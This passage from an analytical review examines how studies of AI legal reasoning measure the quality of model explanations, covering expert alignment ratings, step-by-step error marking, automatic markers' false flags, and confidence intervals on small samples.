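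In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mismatch. Twelve recent models answered 531 short yes-or-no questions on German law and gave reasons. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the decision and the *subsumption*, the step of applying the legal requirements to the facts. Of 6,365 answers, 1,541 had the wrong decision and 175 had the right decision with weak subsumption. Those 175 were only 3.6% of the right decisions, far below the half that Chlapanis and colleagues found not aligned. Mismatches were even rarer on long exam cases. Among 6,959 solutions, 18 had a correct outcome with weak subsumption and 16 had a wrong outcome with sound subsumption.

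Nagl and colleagues regard these cases as failures of consistency, in which the stated answer does not follow from the model's own reasoning. The Maxwell explanation fits that description. The models were better than a fine-tuned Llama-2, but the grading also differed. The grader had the reference answer, and its instructions for the short questions included the rule that a wrong decision "substantially limits the maximum score". Those instructions may have led it to give lower marks to sound reasoning behind a wrong decision, which would make such cases look rarer than they are.

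### What 16 explanations can show

Even with ideal judges, 16 explanations leave a wide margin of error. Suppose that the true share of aligned explanations among the model's right labels is *p*, and that a random sample of *n* gives an observed share *p̂*. The standard error of *p̂* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% *Wilson interval* contains every *p* for which the observed share lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors:

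(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

This is a quadratic inequality in *p*. Its solution is the range

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For eight aligned explanations out of 16, the interval runs from 28% to 72%, so the study is consistent with a model that gives good reasons for anywhere from just over a quarter to nearly three quarters of its correct labels. If a stricter judge had accepted only six, the interval would be 18% to 61%. For the 12 clear explanations out of 16, it is 51% to 90%. The split between knowledge and reasoning errors is even less certain. Eight of the 12 clear errors were errors of knowledge, but the underlying share could be anywhere from 39% to 86%, so the study does not establish that most of the model's clear errors are of this kind.

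When *p̂* is one half, the margin simplifies to *z*/(2√(*n* + *z*²)). A margin of 10 percentage points requires an *n* of 93, or roughly 100, and a margin of 5 points requires about 380. The model labelled about 123 of the development set's 185 candidates correctly, so there were enough right labels for a sample of 100, and the obstacle was presumably the experts' time.

Other researchers use samples of similar size. Namazov and colleagues write that their sample of 30 human rights judgments offers "only directional insight and limited statistical power". By the same formula, a share of one half in a sample of 30 has a margin of error of 17 points.

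These intervals also assume a random sample. Chlapanis and colleagues don't describe how they drew the examples, except that each form contained four "correct" and four "incorrect" labels. They had enlarged the development set because it contained too few correct answers for this analysis, which suggests that they balanced the forms by the candidates' true labels. If so, the sample over-represents correct candidates, which are a minority in the dataset, and the figure of one half could be inaccurate even with a large sample.

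An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the experts found six of eight explanations aligned for correct candidates and two of eight for incorrect ones. If only a fifth of the model's right labels were on correct candidates, the overall share of aligned explanations would be 35%. If the two results were swapped, it would be 65%.

Chlapanis and colleagues describe their result more favorably in the abstract than in the analysis. The abstract says that the system "can produce explanations aligned with the original human analyses, as verified by legal experts". In the analysis, they take the same 16 judgments as an indication "that performance can be deceiving", because a model may do well without accurate reasoning. Both statements are consistent with a result of eight out of 16, but a reader who sees only the abstract will probably expect a higher share.

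### Learning the expert's manner

The model had trained on rewritten versions of several hundred of Glannon's analyses, and the experts then compared its explanations with other analyses by Glannon. This could make it easier for the model's explanations to align with his without better legal reasoning. The model may have learned which rules he tends to cite and how he usually begins explaining why an option is wrong. The explanation about the delivery driver fits this pattern, since it cites the right rule number in the right place but its content is wrong.

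The training and development sets may also have overlapped in substance. The researchers moved 101 entries from the training set to the development set, and they don't report whether they kept all the options of a question together. If they didn't, the model could have trained on the explanation for one option and then been evaluated on another option of the same question.

Chlapanis and colleagues trained a version of the model that would help to separate style from reasoning. GPT-3.5 wrote the training explanations for this version from its own knowledge, without Glannon's analyses. This version scored 60.8% in accuracy and 0.500 in F1, against 65.1% and 0.509 for the version trained on rewritten analyses. Experts could have measured what the analyses contributed by judging explanations from both versions without knowing which was which. Chlapanis and colleagues note that manual evaluation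 is needed here and leave it to future research. The claim in their abstract that Glannon's analyses provide "a superior reasoning signal" is therefore based on these scores, which differ by only 0.009 in F1.

### Other meanings of alignment and clarity

Two studies from 2026 use similar words for different measurements. In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models read the facts of Indian criminal cases, predict which of seven sections of the penal code applied, and give the passage that supported the prediction. Legal experts rated "alignment" from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the explanation "directly and completely supports the predicted statute". The experts were comparing the explanation with the model's own prediction, so a model that predicts the wrong statute can still get a 4 by finding a passage that seems to fit that statute.

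GPT-4 was nearly perfect by this measure, with 47 of its 49 explanations rated 4. But its explanations overlapped much less with the passages lawyers had marked in the same cases. They scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap of word sequences from 0 to 1, while two lawyers annotating the same case averaged 0.79 with each other. Word overlap is a crude measure, because a model can make the same point in different words.

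Adhikary and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-4 chose the right statute, one that punishes rioting, for the wrong reason. GPT-4 cited a scuffle at a hospital, which does not establish rioting. The lawyers had marked a different passage, in which a doctor reported that the accused had led a group that assaulted him and threatened other staff.

Some of the published ratings are hard to understand even on the study's own scale. One model predicted the section on making evidence of an offence disappear. Its explanation received a 4, although the supporting sentence was about claimants who wanted 12% additional compensation under a land acquisition law.

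In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) had a system predict whether Indian appeals succeeded and explain each prediction under headings such as facts, applicable law and reasoning. Three advocates with seven to eight years of experience rated 25 explanations from each of four models for clarity, linking and usefulness, each on a scale of 1 to 5. *Clarity* means that the text is well written and easy to follow, so a fluent argument from a false rule could score 5. *Linking* is how well the explanation connects facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome, and *usefulness* is its practical value to a legal professional. None of these criteria covers whether the explanation gives the court's reasons, though an advocate who had the case document might take those reasons into account.

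GPT-4o mini, the best of the four models, averaged 4.57 for clarity, 4.96 for linking and 4.37 for usefulness. About 80% of its predictions were right. If that rate also held for the 25 explanations in the sample, about five of them defended the wrong outcome. The advocates must then have given those explanations almost full marks for linking, because an average of 4.96 over 75 ratings means they deducted only three points in total. This is a conjecture, since Nair and Anish don't report how many of the 25 predictions were right. It is consistent with their definition of linking, because a wrong outcome can have a well-linked explanation.

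| Study | Experts' criterion | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Alignment | Glannon's analysis |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Clarity | Whether the expert can see the explanation's purpose |
| Adhikary and colleagues | Alignment | The model's predicted statute |
| Nair and Anish | Linking | The model's predicted outcome |
| Nair and Anish | Clarity | Quality of writing and structure |

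A rating of 3.9 out of 4 in one study and a share of 50% in another are therefore not evidence that models improved between the two studies.

### Sound explanations that differ from the expert's

As in the ski case, an explanation can differ from Glannon's and still be legally sound. In the transfer question, a model could have argued that American courts give weight to the plaintiff's choice of court, that Connors chose the district where he lives and worked, and that nothing in the facts is strong enough to override his choice. Glannon's analysis does not mention the plaintiff's choice, so a strict expert might reject this argument. Some of the eight explanations judged "not aligned" may have been sound but different from Glannon's, though the printed one clearly was not.

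Lawyers often agree on a result without sharing all the reasons for it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for this, "incompletely theorized agreements". Experts differ even when they only have to mark the relevant facts. For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), two legal experts marked the passages that supported each alleged violation in the same 40 human rights cases. One marked an average of 485 words per allegation and the other 373.

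German examination law addresses this problem by giving candidates an "answer latitude", as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers. An examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. Courts check this in full when a candidate challenges a grade. The latitude protects the result more than the mark, so a defensible solution with weak arguments may still earn fewer points than a strong one.

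Examiners must also not penalise the same error twice. In the ski case, a candidate might wrongly think that Rhode Island weighs the interests of the parties and the states, and then weigh them carefully. The examiner can deduct points for the wrong rule, but has to judge the weighing as if that rule were correct. With an overall verdict of "not aligned", this candidate gets the same result as one who wrote nonsense throughout.

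Nagl and colleagues instructed their grading model to treat the reference solution as "a guide, not the only defensible solution", and to give full or nearly full points for other defensible reasoning. Even so, the model disagreed with human graders, mainly about presentation and about results reached by a different route from the reference. They found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers by deliberately giving it defensible alternatives.

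Human examiners also have difficulty grading incomplete explanations. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners graded an essay that reached the right result and analysed good faith correctly but did not cite the code section containing the good-faith exception. One examiner considered the citation essential, placed the essay in the tier for a correct answer with unusable reasoning, and gave it 1 point. The other two considered the omission a minor flaw, called the reasoning good, and gave the essay 7 and 8 points.

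## Marking each step of an explanation for errors

The Thai examiners disagreed about how much a single missing citation mattered. Recording each error separately at least shows where such a disagreement lies. Mishra and colleagues marked explanations of Glannon's questions this way. They gave 175 questions to five models from 2023 and 2024: the small open models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Each model wrote its reasoning in steps, then chose an option.

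Two undergraduate and two graduate students marked 120 of the explanations, which came from every model except GPT-4o and covered the same 30 questions. The students treated the last step, which names an option, as the *conclusion* and every earlier step as a *premise*. They could refer to Glannon's analysis and took 30 to 60 minutes per explanation. Mishra and colleagues don't say whether any of the students studied law.

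### Types of error

The students could mark a premise with one or more of three errors. A *misinterpretation* misreads, omits or misapplies part of the law or the question. A *factual hallucination* contradicts the facts in the question or adds made-up ones. A reader can find a hallucination by checking the premise against the question, but usually needs the expert analysis to find a misinterpretation. An *irrelevant premise* doesn't help to answer the question, even if it is true. For example, one question was about the minimum amount in dispute in a diversity case, and a model's explanation included the true premise that the Constitution sets no minimum. The students marked this premise as an error because the minimum comes from a statute.

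The label for the conclusion depends on the chosen option and on the premises.

| | Some premise has an error | Premises have no error but are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | Right conclusion from false premises | Right conclusion from incomplete premises |
| Wrong option | Wrong conclusion from false premises | Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises |

A fifth label covers conclusions that name the right letter but misquote the option's text. The label "false premises" is slightly misleading, because it also covers premises that are true but irrelevant.

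One explanation in the paper reaches the right conclusion from false premises. Castor Chemical, a California company, sues Pollux, also from California, in state court for refusing to manufacture a drug as agreed. Pollux answers that someone else's patent prevented him, and removes the case to federal court. The removal is improper because a case "arises under" federal law only if the plaintiff's own claim relies on federal law, and Castor's claim is for breach of contract, a state-law claim.

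The model chose the right option but argued that the case could not be removed because Castor had brought it in state court. By that reasoning no case could be removed, since every removed case starts in state court. The students marked this premise as a misinterpretation. They also marked the premise that both parties were companies as a hallucination, although this error does not affect the argument. The students themselves mistakenly described Castor's contract claim as a tort.

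### Marla's domicile

Mishra and colleagues illustrate their method mainly with a question about domicile, which determines a person's state citizenship. According to Glannon's introduction, people acquire a domicile in a state when they live there and intend to remain indefinitely. They don't have to plan to stay forever, but they must not intend to leave at a definite time or after a definite event.

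Marla grew up in Montana and moves to Denver for a two-year course in hairdressing. She isn't sure she wants to be a stylist. If she likes the course, she will look for work afterwards in Denver or elsewhere in the West, possibly in Montana. If she doesn't, she will leave it and look for work, hopefully in Denver. She takes a six-month lease. Glannon concludes that she is now domiciled in Colorado because her stay is open-ended.

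Mistral-7B gave five premises before choosing this answer. The first four stated the test and explained that neither the length of the course nor a possible return to Montana determines domicile. The fifth stated that Marla's residence in Colorado, with her intent to stay for the duration of her course, could make Colorado her domicile. That is wrong because intending to stay only until a definite event, such as the end of a course, does not meet the test. Marla meets it because she has no fixed plan to leave when the course ends.

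The *soundness score* of an explanation is

*S* = (number of premises without an error) / (total number of premises)

and its *correctness score* is

*C* = 1 if *S* = 1 and the conclusion is right, otherwise 0.

For Mistral's explanation, *S* = 4/5 = 0.8 and *C* = 0. Another model, explaining the same question, inferred from the six-month lease that Marla did not intend to stay, and concluded that she was still domiciled in Montana. One of the five premises in its explanation was wrong, so it also gets *S* = 0.8 and *C* = 0, although only Mistral chose the right option. Soundness can be perfect when the answer is wrong. On a question about notifying the beneficiaries of a trust fund, a model wrote three premises that the students accepted and then chose the wrong option, which gives *S* = 1 and *C* = 0.

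A model can raise its soundness score by restating the question, because accurate restatements count as error-free premises. Mishra and colleagues found that much of the text in the explanations they studied restated the question, and that most errors occurred in the smaller part where the model drew new inferences. The correctness score instead favors explanations with fewer premises, because an error in any premise loses the whole point.

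### Scores on all 175 questions

At the students' pace, marking all 875 explanations would have taken roughly 440 to 875 hours. Mishra and colleagues therefore built an automatic marker from several calls to GPT-4o. One call checks for any error, another for misinterpretations and a third for irrelevant premises. To find hallucinations, the marker writes questions about each premise and answers them from the text of the legal problem. Another call merges these findings, and the last labels the conclusion.

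The table shows the automatic marker's average scores on the full set. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores by dividing correctness by accuracy. They show the share of right answers whose explanation had no marked error, according to the automatic marker and according to the students on their 30 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Soundness | Correctness | Right answers free of error (automatic) | Right answers free of error (students) |
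|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.371 | 0.623 | 0.131 | 35% | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.451 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 30% | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.417 | 0.607 | 0.217 | 52% | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.417 | 58% | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.784 | 0.445 | 60% | not marked |

The paper's main finding is that correctness averaged 27 percentage points below accuracy. GPT-4o answered 73.7% of the questions correctly but gave a right answer with an error-free explanation on only 44.5%. The most common error in the conclusion was "right conclusion from false premises" for both GPT-4 models, while for the other three it was a wrong conclusion from false premises.

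The gap in percentage points is a poor basis for comparing models. GPT-3.5-turbo has the smallest gap, at 20 points, largely because it gave few right answers. GPT-4o has a gap of 29 points, but a larger share of its right answers had error-free explanations than GPT-3.5-turbo's did.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through superficial patterns rather than by reasoning. An error in an explanation is consistent with this, but the scores don't measure whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

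### How much the automatic marker adds to the gap

The gap between accuracy and correctness is much smaller in the students' marks than in the automatic marker's scores. Of the 120 explanations the students marked, 49 had right answers and 34 of these had no marked error, so correctness was 12.5 points below accuracy. The automatic marker's scores for the same four models on the full set give a gap of about 27 points.

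Part of this difference comes from false flags, which are errors that the automatic marker reports where the students found none. Mishra and colleagues checked the marker by running it on the 120 explanations that the students had marked. It flagged 16 of the 120 premises that the students had accepted in GPT-4-turbo's explanations, or 13%. A single false flag is enough to turn a sound argument into a "right conclusion from false premises". If false flags occurred independently at this rate, a flawless explanation with five premises would have only a 49% chance of receiving none. They seem to have clustered in a few explanations, because the marker accepted 12 of the 16 conclusions that the students had found free of error, or 75%.

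If the marker rejects a quarter of flawless explanations, a true share of 83% would appear as about 62%. This would account for most of the gap between the students' 83% and the automatic 58% for GPT-4-turbo. But the estimate is based on small samples. Four rejections out of 16 give a 95% interval of 10% to 50% for the false rejection rate, and the students' 15 out of 18 gives an interval of 61% to 94%.

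The two percentages also come from different sets of questions. All four models had lower accuracy on the students' 30 questions than on the full 175, so the smaller set was probably harder. Llama-3-8B's results suggest that the marker may also have behaved differently on the full set. The marker flagged about a quarter of Llama's premises in the students' sample, but about half of the premises in an average Llama explanation across all 175 questions (a soundness score of 0.493). The check also used the explanations from which Mishra and colleagues had developed their error types, so the marker may do worse on new ones.

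Small inconsistencies in the paper add to the uncertainty. The students' scores imply that 15 of GPT-4-turbo's 18 right answers had no error, but a separate count of their labels gives 16 of 17, or 94%. That count lists only 29 conclusions for 30 explanations. An appendix also gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 82.56% instead of 73.7%. The higher figure may include 11 answers in which GPT-4o named the right letter but misquoted the option. Counting these as right would raise its accuracy to about 80% and lower the share of its right answers with error-free explanations from 60% to 56%.

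The students' marks may in turn be too lenient. The students knew the right answer before they judged the premises, so they may have searched harder for mistakes when the model had chosen the wrong option. The automatic marker also received the expert answer and could have had the same bias, but it evidently still flagged many premises in explanations that reached the right answer.

The results depend heavily on which model does the marking. When Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and kept the same prompts, the new marker found about 78% of the errors in Mistral's premises but accepted only about 21% of the clean premises, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. With Gemini as the marker, hardly any explanation would have received a correctness score of 1. False flags are also common outside law. *LSR-Ben* (2026) used logic and science problems to compare general language models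 with process reward models, which are trained specifically to score reasoning steps. The general models more often flagged a sound step before the first real error, but were less likely to miss the error.

The automatic marker also scores some explanations too highly, because it can't detect that a necessary step is missing. It therefore misses the error of reaching a right conclusion from incomplete premises. Mishra and colleagues consider this error very rare, and the students found it only once in 120 explanations. But the Llama-2 explanation of the ski accident is arguably an example, because it never states Rhode Island's choice-of-law rule. Every step it does contain could pass, so it could get a correctness score of 1.

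### False flags, harmless errors and unsound reasoning

If GPT-4o guessed blindly among four options whenever its reasoning was unsound, its accuracy of 0.737 would imply that 88% of its right answers rest on sound reasoning. The automatic marker found sound reasoning behind 60% of them. For that figure to hold, GPT-4o would have to choose the right option 53% of the time when its explanation contains an error, about twice the 25% expected from blind guessing.

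The students found a flaw in the premises or conclusion of 86 of the 120 explanations. Only 15 of those 86 (17%) ended in the right answer, slightly below the rate of blind guessing, so the errors the students found had usually led the model to a wrong answer. But when the automatic marker found an error in an explanation by either GPT-4 model, the answer was still right more than half the time. Many of the marker's flags must therefore concern something other than a mistake that changes the answer, unless these two models reached their answers in a way their explanations don't show.

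Some of the errors that the automatic marker flagged were not errors. In a third explanation of Marla's question, a model called her intent "somewhat ambiguous" and described her plans accurately. It then concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado because she had no definite plans to leave. The marker labelled the remark about ambiguity a misinterpretation, so the explanation counted as a "right conclusion from false premises". But Mishra and colleagues write of Marla's "ambiguous plans" when they introduce the example, and the model gave the same essential reason as Glannon.

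Nobody checked the marker's judgments of GPT-4o's explanations, so its rate of false flags there is unknown. If the marker wrongly rejected a quarter of the flawless ones, as it did for GPT-4-turbo, the true share of flawless explanations would be about 80%. GPT-4o's explanations were the longest, with 5.6 premises on average, which gave the marker more chances to raise a false flag. But GPT-4o was marking its own explanations, so a legal misconception that led it to write a false premise could also lead it to accept that premise.

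Other flagged errors did no harm. The automatic marker flagged 52 of GPT-4o's explanations as reaching right conclusions from false premises. Of these, 28 contained a misinterpretation, 10 a hallucination and 25 an irrelevant premise, and some contained more than one type. So at least 14 had irrelevant premises as their only fault. If we count those 14 as sound, the sound share of GPT-4o's right answers rises from 60% to 71%. Hallucinations may also be harmless, such as when a model calls Pollux a company.

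That leaves the 28 explanations with a misinterpretation, about 22% of GPT-4o's right answers, as the main candidates for unsound reasoning. Some of them were probably flagged by mistake, like the one in Marla's case. Among explanations with false premises, about 96% of those with wrong conclusions contained a misinterpretation, though the paper's text gives the impression that this figure covers right conclusions too. For right conclusions, the average across the five models was 70%, and GPT-4o's rate was 54%.

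The marker's figure of 60% therefore probably underestimates how often GPT-4o's right answers had sound explanations. False flags and harmless errors could account for most of the gap between 60% and the 88% that the guessing model predicts, though the two corrections overlap, so adding them would overstate their effect. Accounting for missing steps would lower the estimate again, but nobody has measured by how much.

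### Deciding which errors count

A marker has to decide how to treat errors that follow from earlier ones. In the explanation that placed Marla's domicile in Montana, the students traced the wrong conclusion back to the premise about her lease. *LEGO* (2026), a study of a system for legal questions, builds this dependence into its error types by assigning each failure to the earliest step after which the system can no longer reach the right answer. If a model starts from the wrong provision and later seems to face a conflict between rules, only the first mistake counts. This works for diagnosing wrong answers, but it cannot classify a right answer with a bad reason, because no step put the right answer out of reach.

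*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which concerns logic puzzles, divides every step into its own premise and conclusion. It labels a step "fortuitous correctness" when a flawed premise happens to produce a correct conclusion. A marker can use this label to show which step was right by luck, which in Castor's case was the step from "brought in state court" to "cannot be removed".

A list of errors also depends on how researchers plan to use it. Legal experts helped define eight error types for *LegalReasoner* (2025), a system that predicts court judgments, so that it could repair each type differently. When it finds a misapplied legal principle, for example, it looks up the statute and precedents and rechecks every required element. Another type is miscalculated compensation, which matters in a judgment but is rarely relevant to a multiple-choice question about procedure.

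Mishra and colleagues also tried to use their error types to improve the models' answers. They added the definitions to prompts for Llama-3-8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using four prompting methods. Llama's accuracy rose with all four, by up to 4 points, while Gemini's rose with two and fell with the other two. The researchers measured only accuracy in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the explanations became sounder.

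German exam grading gives partial credit for an imperfect solution, but the correctness score gives none. In the study by Nagl and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.8 of 100 points on 579 published exam cases, and 83% of its solutions passed. Very few could have passed if a single error were enough to fail a solution. In the same study, weak subsumption appeared in 3.6% of right decisions, far below the 40% of GPT-4o's right answers that had some marked error. Part of this gap may be due to newer models, but the German grader was also looking for a more serious defect.

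Awarding points can also reveal a fault that step-by-step marking misses. Nagl and colleagues describe solutions of more than 2,000 words, written by the strongest models, that earned at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth. A student marking such a solution step by step might find every sentence correct, while an examiner would notice that the model had hardly discussed the difficult issue.

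### Nine types of error in explanations of Vietnamese law

*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) compared overall ratings with error counts for the same explanations. The task was to explain a statute, so there was no answer key. Le chose 60 difficult articles from Vietnam's Penal Code, Civil Code and Land Law and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-1 to explain each in simple terms with a practical example. Each model explained every article twice, which produced 480 outputs.

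Five law students rated the outputs for legal accuracy from 1 to 5 and marked the errors in them. Legal experts from Hanoi Open University had helped refine the nine error types. The table lists each type and the number of times it occurred.

| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a core element | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Omits an exception | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
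| Hallucination | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Misinterprets a legal term | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplifies | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignores a cross-referenced article | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts itself | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant example | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Incorrect example | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| **All errors** | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |
| **Accuracy rating (1–5)** | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 |

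Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy rating and also the most errors, an average of 1.6 per output. Grok-1 had fewer than half as many errors but a lower rating. Le concludes that Claude's rating is misleading because the model handled the simpler parts of the articles well and failed on the hardest ones.

The most common error overall, occurring 110 times, was an incorrect example, in which the model described a relevant situation but drew the wrong legal conclusion from it. A model can restate an article by staying close to the wording in its prompt, but to write an example it has to invent facts and apply the rule to them, which is closer to what a lawyer does with a new case. A reader who checked only whether the summary matched the article would miss these errors.

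The example counted for little in the accuracy rating, which was a weighted average of four scores, with 40% for preserving the content of the rule, 30% for completeness, 20% for clarity and 10% for the example. An output with full marks on everything else and the lowest mark for its example would still get 4.6 out of 5. The example's score measured its relevance, so a relevant example with a wrong legal conclusion might lose no marks.

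These weights don't fully explain the reversal between Claude and Grok-1. Without the two types of example error, Claude still has 144 errors and Grok-1 has 49. Grok-1 had no omissions of core elements and no misinterpretations, the errors one would expect to lower the two most heavily weighted scores most. Yet its average rating was 0.61 points below the maximum, and even the lowest possible mark for every example would account for only 0.4 of that. The same students must have seen weaknesses in Grok-1's outputs that they didn't record as errors, or overlooked errors in Claude's when they gave their general ratings.

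In the error counts, a missing exception that could send someone to prison counts the same as a slightly irrelevant example, and a model that writes longer, more ambitious explanations has more chances to make mistakes. Le also acknowledges that law students may miss subtle errors that a practising lawyer would notice.

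## Reasoning quality and correct predictions in human rights cases

Le's task had no right answer to predict, so it could not show whether a model that explains the law well also answers correctly. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, predict how the European Court of Human Rights had decided real complaints about freedom of expression. Law students then rated the model's reasoning against the Court's. The ratings were almost unrelated to whether the predictions were right.

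### The Court's four-step test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. A state may restrict this freedom under certain conditions, which the European Court of Human Rights checks in four steps.

1. *Interference.* Did the state restrict the applicant's freedom of expression at all? If it did not, there is no violation.
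2. *Lawfulness.* Did the restriction have a basis in national law, and was that law clear enough for people to foresee its effects? If not, there is a violation.
3. *Legitimate aim.* Did the restriction serve one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as national security or the prevention of crime? If not, there is a violation.
4. *Necessity.* Was the restriction "necessary in a democratic society"? The state must have given relevant and sufficient reasons, and the restriction must be proportionate to its aim. National authorities have some latitude here, which the Court calls their margin of appreciation.

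### Three prompts and the students' ratings

Raina and colleagues collected 30 cases that the Court had published since April 2025. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law from each judgment, about 5,000 words on average, and the application numbers of the precedents the Court had cited, but not their texts. The model had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

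The researchers used three prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked for a step-by-step assessment by the Court's standards but didn't specify the steps. In the expert prompt, they set out the four steps. With the guide prompt, the model first read the Court's official guide to Article 10, derived its own method from it, and then applied that method to the case.

The expert prompt printed in the paper's appendix has the outcomes of step 4 reversed, so a necessary restriction counts as a violation. GPT-5.4 can't have followed this step consistently as printed, because its accuracy was about the same as with the other prompts. In the appendix's example from a Turkish case, it classified the restriction as unnecessary and predicted a violation.

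Under an expert's supervision, three senior law students with training in the Court's case law rated outputs for 22 of the cases. They saw two outputs for the same case side by side, along with the facts and the Court's own assessment. For each output, they recorded which of the four steps occurred and rated the *comprehensiveness* of each step against the Court's treatment from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated the whole text's *conciseness*, meaning its freedom from irrelevant material, from 1 to 5.

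| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 | 0.82 |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 | 0.77 |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 | 0.77 |
| Always "violation" | – | – | – | 0.77 |

GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the steps of the four-step test even when the prompt didn't name them, so it had evidently learned the test already. With the plain prompt, it left out the lawfulness step in about one case in ten. Missing steps count as 0, which accounts for roughly a third of the difference in comprehensiveness between the plain and expert prompts. The students found the model's biggest shortcomings in the necessity step, whichever prompt it had.

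Raina and colleagues call the model's analyses "structurally complete but substantively shallow", which is harsh for averages around 4, or "good" on their scale. They write that all the averages fall between 3 and 4, which doesn't match their table. The conference abstract of *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* also describes the human raters as stricter than the language models that graded the same outputs, but in the full paper the humans gave slightly higher marks for comprehensiveness. Some of the wording may date from an earlier set of ratings.

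### What a correlation of 0.08 can show

The students rated 60 outputs. Comprehensiveness barely correlated with a correct prediction (*r* = 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one). Outputs with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. Raina and colleagues conclude that reasoning quality "carries essentially no signal" about whether the prediction matches the Court's decision.

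The correctness of the predictions varied little, which made any correlation with the ratings hard to detect. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always predicting a violation would give an accuracy of 0.77. The expert and guide prompts were also right in 17 cases, and the plain prompt in 18. No two prompts differed in correctness on more than one case, so all the wrong predictions must come from the same five cases.

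Raina and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 was biased towards predicting violations. If it predicted one in nearly every case, whether it was right depended almost entirely on whether the Court found a violation. The correlation of 0.08 would then mean that the students gave GPT-5.4's arguments for a violation similar ratings whether or not the Court had found one.

With *g* = 0.77, the guessing formula gives a sound share of zero for the expert and guide prompts. Yet the students rated the explanations from those prompts above 4 out of 5 on average. So accuracy no better than the majority baseline doesn't show that the reasoning is bad.

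The sample is also small. Raina and colleagues give no margin of error for *r*, but one can calculate it with Fisher's transformation:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For *r* = 0.08 and *n* = 60, *z* is 0.080, with a standard error of 0.132. Converted back to a correlation, the 95% interval is −0.18 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with a moderate positive relation.

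Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 60 outputs as independent when they come from only 22 cases. Some cases appeared in more than one pairing of prompts, and any two pairings share a prompt, so unless the researchers generated new texts for each pairing, the students must have rated some outputs twice, and at most 52 of the 60 are distinct. Counting each case once (*n* = 22) would give an interval of −0.35 to 0.49.

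Noisy ratings pull a correlation towards zero, an effect called *attenuation*. If the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, then

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ)

where *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the measures, the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences. Suppose that *R*ₓ is 0.25 for the comprehensiveness ratings and that correctness has no measurement error (*R*ᵧ = 1). The observed correlation is then half the true one. The estimate would rise from 0.08 to 0.16, and the interval for 60 independent outputs would widen to between −0.36 and 0.65. The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, but the students' chance-corrected agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.09, so the reliability may well have been low.

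The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. When nearly all explanations are of similar quality, quality can't predict much, even if it would in a more varied sample. The five models that Mishra and colleagues compared varied far more in ability, and the two most accurate also had the highest soundness scores.

So accuracy was a poor indicator of how well GPT-5.4 reasoned about these cases, but the data don't show that reasoning and accuracy are unrelated. Comprehensive reasoning also isn't necessarily sound, because a model can discuss every step at length and still get the law wrong.

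### The prisoner's printouts

Raina and colleagues illustrate the model's weaknesses with *Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights case and one of the five that the model got wrong. Abdül Samed Tergek was in a Turkish prison for membership of an organisation that Türkiye classes as terrorist. In October 2018 the prison withheld 31 pages of internet printouts that his sister had posted to him. A judge later ruled this unlawful because nobody had properly assessed the content, and Tergek received the pages a year late. In December 2018 the prison withheld another 61 pages, sent by his wife, because of the general risks of internet printouts. Tergek said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material on real-estate management, which he was studying. The Turkish courts upheld this second refusal.

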